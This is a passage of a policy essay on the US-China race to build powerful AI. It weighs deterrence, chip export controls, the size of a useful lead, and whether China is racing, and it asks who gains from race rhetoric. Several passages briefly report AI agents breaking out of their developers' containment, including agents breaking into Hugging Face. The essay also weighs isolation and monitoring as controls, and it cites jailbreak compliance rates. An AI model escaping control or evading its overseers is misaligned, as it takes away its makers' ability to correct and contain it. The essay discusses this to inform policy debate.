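Together, *The Manhattan Trap* and Fearon's chapter pose a dilemma for supporters of an all-out race. If superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence, rivals have a strong reason to attack, and an AI that escaped could defeat its makers too. If it can't, a country can survive coming second, and a large risk of losing control is not worth taking. But a government may not know which is true and might race as insurance. Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker in that case, because the government would be giving up a smaller chance of safety to avoid a smaller chance of defeat.

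### If superintelligence is distant or controllable

Some researchers think superintelligence is too far away to worry about. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that an AI trying to improve itself would run into bottlenecks, and that each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Rendall and colleagues call his paper one of the strongest against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. Fearon adds that even with a brilliant weapon design, an army can't use the weapon without factories, training and thousands of small decisions.

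Recent progress has weakened the case that superintelligence is distant. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many experts now expect this within a decade, according to Rendall and colleagues, and AI already does much of the programming at AI companies. Fearon's point about factories has held up better, because software cannot make steel or train a tank crew by thinking faster. That is a good reason to doubt that a lead in AI would bring military dominance overnight, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only computers.

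Others think people could control even very capable AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended the methods engineers use for other risky systems, such as limiting what the AI can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. Mueller thinks AI is unlikely, at least in the near term, to seize weapons on a large scale and start a war by itself, and he considers such an outcome avoidable.

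The break-outs partly support this view, because better isolation would have prevented at least some of them. But the agents escaped from companies that are among the most skilled in the world and had strong reasons to contain them. Isolation is also harder to maintain when an AI operates weapons or runs a military network. Even if control is possible, it takes careful work, so someone who expects it to succeed can still oppose a race that leaves too little time for that work.

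Rendall and colleagues point out that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, but are also unlikely to prepare for losing control of it. Discussing RAND's research on preventive attack, the newsletter Import AI similarly warned that telling officials how powerful AI could become might make them more willing to strike a rival. Warnings about superintelligence are therefore safer if they stress that the winner could lose control too, since a government that hears only about the benefits of winning has a reason to race or attack.

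## Would it be safer for the United States to stay ahead?

Many people who take these dangers seriously still want the United States to build powerful AI before China does. They expect AI to determine which country is strongest, and they fear that an authoritarian government in the lead would coerce other countries or make repression permanent. They also think a comfortable lead would let American developers slow down when a model looked dangerous. This last claim matters most to people worried about losing control of AI, and the evidence for it so far is limited and mixed.

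### From Aschenbrenner to Trump

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat an army of about the same size in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring an equally one-sided victory, even over a nuclear power.

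Aschenbrenner also feared a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders, but robots that obeyed a single leader would not, and AI could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He said his argument did not depend on American values being better. He preferred democracy because nobody knows what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes.

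He expected that making AI safe might require developers to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could do this, but one with a two-month lead would be too frightened to try. He had little hope for a treaty. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely limit their nuclear weapons because each kept thousands, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side almost nothing. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, a secret project would be far more tempting.

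Similar ideas soon reached Washington. In its annual report of November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang told him in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that America must win the AI war. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data and software to AI companies and the Pentagon. Six weeks later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Schmidt, warning that a bid for dominance would endanger every country.

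In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies instead of a national programme. This "entente" would gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, added that members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other against AI-enabled attacks. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join, but on those terms the Chinese government would first have to give up some of its main methods of control.

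In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei responds to people who think China could not exploit a lead in AI. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country, because AI might find its submarines, manipulate the people who operate its weapons, or disable the satellites it uses to detect launches. He admits that perhaps none of this is feasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on that. He also thinks that only a country with comparably powerful AI could defend itself against AI weapons, and that the leading country could use each model to build the next until nobody could catch up.

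Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, about where they are now, but China deploys them faster and gains an economic and military advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

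Trump agrees that the United States should win but wants much less caution. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he accepted a need for some guardrails, without naming any, and thought winning would itself help with the risks. Two weeks later, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he said the United States was leading "by a lot" and would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported that he also thought governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies.

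Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to have a lead partly so that it can slow down when it must, while Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down.

### What chip controls are meant to do

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to keep its lead without developing AI faster. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Developers need these chips to train models, run them for customers, and test ideas for better ones. A country with more chips can therefore build larger models and make more discoveries, and its advantage should grow as AI does more of the research.

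Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which is hard to explain if the chip shortage is so severe. Anthropic blames smuggling, the use of American chips in data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, American export law covered the sale of chips but not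 remote access to them, so the controls did not stop Chinese companies from using chips in data centres abroad. If Anthropic is right, Chinese progress should slow once the United States closes these routes, but if Chinese companies still keep pace, the controls matter less than their supporters think.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that controls encourage China to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains that Washington cannot cut off. This matters little if the decisive AI arrives within two or three years, before Chinese factories catch up. If it takes ten years or more, the controls may have helped to create a stronger competitor. Ding adds that they make cooperation on safety harder, especially if governments later want to use features built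 into chips to check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

The American government has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach lists looser export controls among the political developments that differ from Aschenbrenner's forecasts, though Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have been more accurate.

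### Does the better model win the war?

Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to another. China would have a serious advantage if it could break into American weapons and power grids, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, but not if it merely scored higher on a general test. He also doubts that one country would lead in everything. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China had more AI in its factories and vehicles.

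Ding objects to Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". He found in his research that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies slowly, and mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. He also thinks China is worse at spreading technology than Anthropic assumes, citing the fact that its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

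A reader commented under Ding's article that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly. Ding had mentioned it, but his evidence was an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up its poor work. That was a fair warning about AI at that stage, but the models have improved a great deal since.

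The Pentagon took roughly six months to replace Claude in Project Maven, even though it was only changing suppliers in a system that already used language models. New weapons and the units to operate them would presumably take longer.

Anthropic's view is strongest for cyberattacks, because a country can copy software to thousands of computers in a day. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. But the same model helped Mozilla fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025, so Ding doubts that such models help attackers more than defenders. Even a lead of a few months is useful here, because the country that gets such a model first has a chance to repair its own systems before its rival can attack them.

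In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single improvement in AI would let its owner overpower a rival one step behind. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival could prevent that by stealing its models. They put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, where only level five reliably stops the most capable states. Aschenbrenner made a similar point about theft and called for much stricter security at American laboratories.

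### What would China do with a lead?

The Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so the fear that it would use better AI for repression is well founded. But it does not need to lead the world in AI to repress its own people. Amodei recognises this when he warns that several rival powers could each have strong AI and use it to control their own populations. An American lead would do little to protect Chinese citizens if second-best AI were good enough to monitor them. Chip controls might help more, by limiting how many copies of a model the police could run.

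It is harder to say whether China would impose its system on other countries. Aschenbrenner said he did not know the Chinese government's intentions, and based his case on the government's record and the risk of being wrong. Ding thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping up in AI to authoritarian rule around the world. He compares that prediction to the earlier American belief that the internet would spread democracy, which also overestimated how much technology changes politics. His comparison is a good reason to doubt that selling AI would turn other countries into dictatorships. It is less relevant to military threats against Taiwan, which would not depend on China persuading anyone.

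A lead is also dangerous in a democracy's hands. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of worries, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. AI takes few people to operate, so a government could get around officials who would refuse an illegal order. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He wants to ban mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at democracies' own citizens. A writer in Current Affairs called his division between good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", since Amodei was offering the technology to an American government that had just invaded another country. The criticism weakens the case for trusting whichever democracy leads, but it is not evidence that a Chinese lead would be safer.

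### Have leaders spent their lead on safety?

Companies that were ahead have sometimes used their lead for safety. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but kept it for research instead of releasing it, which let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so they could fix weaknesses in their software before others had a similar model.

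There are also clear failures. In 2023 OpenAI, then the leader, promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it never kept the promise. The successes were all delays or limits on release that lasted months. No company has yet used its lead to stop developing stronger models for a long period.

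A lead gives AI developers an opportunity to be careful, but it improves safety only if they take it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a developer will not stop when a model fails.

American companies also compete with each other. One that is a year ahead of every Chinese company may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, and it would lose customers if it paused alone. The United States could therefore use a national lead to pause only if the companies agreed to do so or the government made them. Trump's remarks suggest that his administration would not force them to pause.

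Ding doubts that a large American lead would be safer, citing a racing model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the passage he quotes is about adding more teams to a race. In the same model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful when the teams know each other's strength. The model assumes that the leader wants to avoid disaster and uses its whole lead to do so, and recent history gives more reason to doubt that assumption than the mathematics does.

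### How large would the lead have to be?

Supporters have suggested several figures, all larger than the current American lead of roughly three to eight months.

| Source | Lead | What it would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 1 to 3 years | A victory as one-sided as the Gulf War |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | About 2 years | Enough time to deal with safety |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12 to 24 months | Democracies set the rules for AI |
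| Amodei, June 2026 | 3 years | Superiority like that of Second World War marines over medieval swordsmen |

The Gulf War comparison shows why the size of a lead matters. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, a two-year lead equals 20 years of progress at the old speed, about the technological gap between the coalition and Iraq. A five-month lead equals only about four years. Countries often fight with weapons four years older than their enemy's, and they do not always lose.

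Aschenbrenner allows that a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough. But the faster AI improved, the more a country would lose by pausing for safety. A country that stopped for six months to check its models would give up what he considers a decisive military advantage, and its leaders might well refuse. The pause would use up the lead they were relying on for deterrence.

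The size of the lead may also not matter if nobody knows how to control superintelligence. For this reason, Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy is flawed and works against American security. He expects developers to build AGI before they learn to control it, in which case the winning coalition would be the first to lose control. An extra two years would help only if researchers could solve the control problem in about that time.

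### How would China respond?

China would respond if the United States pulled ahead. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to act. He cites a report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which suggested that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent. Burdette and Demelash thought such a preventive attack unlikely, but China also has milder options, such as spying more and spending more on its own chips, which would still make the lead harder to keep.

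Aschenbrenner accepts the danger and expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first while several countries are close to superintelligence. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. Anthropic similarly expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large.

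But China would have to trust the promise. A country strong enough to defeat China without serious losses would also be strong enough to break its word later, and Chinese leaders would know this when they decided whether to sign or to sabotage the project. If nuclear weapons still protected China, as Fearon expects, the promise would be easier to believe, but then the American lead would not be decisive.

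Aschenbrenner's model for the deal is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. The history does not fit his proposal very well. In 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal and helped negotiate the text. The Soviet Union joined as one of the countries that kept their weapons, whereas Aschenbrenner wants China, the main rival today, to accept second place.

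*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on an internet forum, goes further, arguing that portraying AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Chinese officials can read such essays, and the commission's report, an official American document, openly called for a race.

### If only one side holds back

Supporters of staying ahead reply that American restraint does not bind China. If American companies stopped for a year, Chinese companies could use the time to overtake them, and the most capable AI might then belong to developers who test it less. Anthropic says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for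 American models.

These figures raise concerns about terrorism and crime, but they don't show which country's developers are better at keeping control of their AI. In a September 2026 essay prompted partly by the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Amodei credited American companies with "carefully preventing" alignment risks. The best-known escapes were by American models, perhaps because those models are more capable or because American companies disclose more.

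Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to argue that racing is not in a country's own interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff for a mutual race because it could end in catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff as racers see it | Payoff after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
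| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer always the best choice. But even with their changes, a country never does worse by racing. If the rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back is better only if it makes the rival less likely to race, as they believe it would. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China holds back while the United States races. Racing then yields 1.4 on average, and the United States would do better to hold back only if doing so raised that chance above about 47%.

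Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and they leave out the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory. If a mutual race were worth less than 0, holding back would be better even against a rival certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do against such a rival, the case that most worries people who want to stay ahead. So the disagreement depends on how China would react to American restraint and whether a race is more dangerous than losing one.

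A country can also lengthen its lead without developing AI faster. Better security at laboratories would make models harder to steal, and chip controls slow the rival down. Both could give American developers more time, whereas a crash programme like the commission's would use that time up. Both could still frighten China, and they make AI safer only if the companies or the government then decide to develop it more slowly.

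## Is there really a race, and who gains from saying so?

The case for staying ahead assumes that China is trying to win. Some researchers think the race is partly a story that American companies and officials repeated until it seemed obvious. Critics of the idea of a race make three claims: that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race, that China is not trying to build superintelligence first, and that talking about a race helps to start one. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true even if the others were false.

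### Does military spending on AI amount to an arms race?

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, wrote in 2019 that the idea of an AI arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre agreed in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and not a weapon that armies can stockpile.

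Scharre then applied a definition of an arms race from Michael Wallace, whose 1979 study linked arms races to war. Wallace counted a buildup as an arms race only if at least two rivals were increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and were doing so because of each other and not for domestic reasons. He put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20% to 25%.

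Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share of the budget at roughly 1%. He thought the real competition was over whose armed forces could learn to use the technology.

A small share can still grow quickly. The Pentagon's official AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy.

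The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 is a harder test for Scharre's argument. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That increase alone would raise the whole military budget by about 5%, which Wallace considered a normal year's growth for all military spending. The total request was $1.5 trillion, a rise of 42%.

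These are requests, and Congress may approve much less. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the group's money was in the base budget. Not all of the group's money would pay for AI. A Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", the last of which means supplying troops under attack.

Wallace's definition also requires a second country whose military spending is growing fast. China's official military budget has grown by about 7% a year, above his normal range but below his threshold for a race. Russia's spending has grown much faster, mainly because of its war in Ukraine. Even if Congress approved everything, the United States would not clearly be in an arms race with either country by this definition.

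Scharre considers the competition dangerous whether or not it is an arms race, so the label matters less than the dispute suggests. He calls it a security dilemma, and fears that armed forces will hand more decisions to machines to keep up with each other, or field systems before testing them properly. His example of rushed testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Under pressure to meet deadlines, testers had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash killing 19. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Armed forces can therefore rush testing without an arms race, and might keep doing so even if everyone agreed that there wasn't one.

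### Is China trying to build superintelligence first?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge University who studies the risks of frontier AI, made the best-known case against the idea of a race in his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He compared American claims about a race with what Chinese officials and companies were saying and doing. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes critics who object that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win".

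Chinese policy documents provide the main evidence. Transformer reported that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aim is for factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI, partly to help the economy cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring ways to develop general AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than the goal of a race.

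The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a crash programme to build AGI would probably require. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would not be enough to reach it. Some leading Chinese scientists believe that a true AGI would need a body to learn from the physical world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that there was a race to AGI, but that it was between American companies.

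This is good evidence that superintelligence was not an official Chinese goal. It is weaker evidence about secret plans, although a project on that scale would need data centres that are hard to hide. Chinese leaders may still care who leads in AI. In October 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The PLA's wish to use AI in war is also well documented, and the PLA can pursue that without believing in superintelligence.

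Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government's plans suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, have all said they want to build AGI. Their budgets are much smaller than their American competitors'. Transformer reported that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than the budgets imply.

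By November 2026, some of these companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies now seemed to jacquesthibs to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they could start the process that Amodei fears without expecting the outcome he does. This could happen even if the Chinese government had not chosen to race.

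#### The *Qiushi* essay

In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with people's expectations and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers understood "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy.

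The essay had precedents. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, ran a dialogue about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher who heads a safety institute in Beijing. In July Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

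The *Qiushi* essay is awkward for both sides of the argument. The Party's journal is discussing an intelligence explosion, so it is hard to maintain that Chinese officials have never heard of one. But while its author warned about the danger, he or she did not describe any advantage in getting there first or call for a slowdown. An official who believed all of it could decide to develop AI more carefully, or could decide that China must understand the technology before the Americans do.

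Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore holds only in part today. There is still no public sign of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also thought in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, although the rhetoric had shifted in that direction. But Chinese laboratories are now working on methods similar to those of American laboratories, and superintelligence is no longer a purely American preoccupation.

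### The missile gap

Sceptics often compare the fear of Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American experts thought it was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence officials estimated that the Soviets could have 100 of these missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy attacked the government over the gap while running for president.

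In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the officials cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was smaller. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser to the US government, who said the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40, so the gap was about ten to one in America's favour.

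The Air Force, which expected to operate most of the new American missiles, had argued for the higher estimates. The Army and Navy had doubted those estimates, but officials gave their views little weight. Ellsberg later regretted his part in the build-up.

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) applies the comparison to Amodei's proposal and argues that people who think pacing would let China win misjudge what China can do. The comparison fits best where outsiders have to guess, as they did about Soviet missiles. Nobody outside China knows how many advanced chips its companies have smuggled in or how well the PLA's software works. The engineer Missy Cummings has pointed out that a country can also fake progress in AI fairly easily, and so lead its rivals to spend heavily to match something that doesn't exist.

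The missile gap is a poor comparison for the AI models themselves. In 1958 no American could inspect a Soviet missile, but anyone can download the best Chinese models and test how far behind they are. Most people who warn about China also say it is catching up, whereas the missile gap was a claim that the Soviet Union was already ahead. The Chinese models are real, though the people warning about them could be wrong about what China would do with better ones.

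A mistaken belief in a race can also be reasonable at the time. The Bulletin's other example is the American atomic bomb, which scientists urged the government to build because they feared a German one. In June 1942 German leaders decided against a crash programme because they expected it to take three or four years. The article still concludes that the Americans were right to start, given how little they knew. Better intelligence about Germany would have helped more than scepticism alone, and the same is probably true of AI rivals.

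### How the idea spread in Washington

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes technology companies as power brokers in the American debate about China. It traces how the industry has used the idea of a race to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One co-author wrote Transformer's article, which is largely based on the paper, and another edits Transformer, so the two accounts are not independent.

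According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in government money, saying that OpenAI had to keep pace with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". *The New Yorker*, which uncovered the story, quoted one official who later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

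In 2021, Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. *Wired* traced the 2022 export controls to a small group of officials who had overlapped at CSET and a White House science office. After ChatGPT came out, more of President Biden's advisers began to think that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Axios reporters wrote that every private conversation they had with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

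Biden's officials had used the race as a reason to withhold chips. Trump's officials kept talking about a race but drew different conclusions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology, which was a reason to export chips as well as software. In Congress, members of both parties talked about a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

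Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington people could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The history supports this, since people cited competition with China to defend a merger of military and commercial AI, a ban on selling chips, and permission to sell them. It's much weaker evidence that companies caused the policies, because it doesn't show what officials would have decided if nobody had mentioned China. Officials also had their own reasons, including the announced aim of China's State Council to lead the world, and they imposed chip controls that Nvidia, one of the industry's most powerful companies, opposed.

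### Who gains?

The table draws on Transformer's examples to show what each company has argued, directly or through groups it funds, and what it could gain if the government agreed.

| Company | Argument | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | Military contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Scale AI | America must win the AI war | Military contracts, including a $249 million deal in 2022 |
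| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster approval of data centres and freer use of copyrighted text for training |
| Meta | A patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead | Fewer state regulations |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily | Controls that hold back Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Chip sales to China |

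Investors have similar interests. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website urging Californians to oppose a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner started a fund after publishing his essay on the race. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it invested in the energy, chip and data-centre companies that would profit from the build-out he had recommended. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

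Several people who once warned about military AI, including Musk and Hassabis, now help run companies that supply the Pentagon. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later lost its military business because it insisted on keeping two restrictions, a choice that is hard to explain by a desire for contracts alone.

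Such contracts are not yet the main thing the largest AI companies stand to gain. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so $200 million would have been less than 2% of it. Rules on safety testing, copyright or data centres could affect its whole business. Contracts matter more to Palantir, which earns about half its revenue from governments.

#### Why an interest does not make a claim false

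Before the First World War, H. H. Mulliner, who ran a British arms company and wanted orders for naval guns, repeatedly warned his government that Germany was preparing to build warships faster. His warnings contributed to a public panic in 1909. Germany was building a powerful navy, as he said, but by 1912 it had completed far fewer battleships than the alarmists had predicted. Someone who stands to profit from a warning may still be describing a real danger, but has a reason to exaggerate it.

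Checking each claim therefore makes more sense than dismissing the speaker. Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. If he meant all spending, he was wrong by the best available figures, since Stanford's researchers counted more than eight times as much private AI investment in the United States as in China in 2023. He may have meant government spending, which is much harder to count. Amodei's claim that Chinese companies are close behind has better support, because outsiders have tested their models. His further claim that a Chinese lead would bring military dominance is harder to test, and his company would gain from the controls he wants.

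People who deny that there is a race have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if Washington worries less about China, and the Chinese government would like the export controls on chips lifted. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which paid for some of the think-tank work behind Biden's policy and gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation has thus supported both promoters and critics of the idea of a race.

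### Can talk of a race create one?

Critics' greatest fear is that American responses to an imagined race could set off a security dilemma and push China into a real race.

In June 2026 a Cambridge University project published a collection of essays on the idea of an AI arms race, announced in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors thought the idea was powerful less because it was accurate than because it could bring about a race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of earlier research, found the same worry among other critics. Rendall and colleagues, who don't think China is racing yet, warn that it may feel forced to start. In 2021 Scharre advised governments not to claim that there was an AI arms race, since this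 could encourage other countries to skip tests.

The aftermath of the missile gap gives this idea some support. The United States later deployed more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had even more. A race that had existed mainly in American estimates became real. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so nobody can say how much the mistaken estimates contributed.

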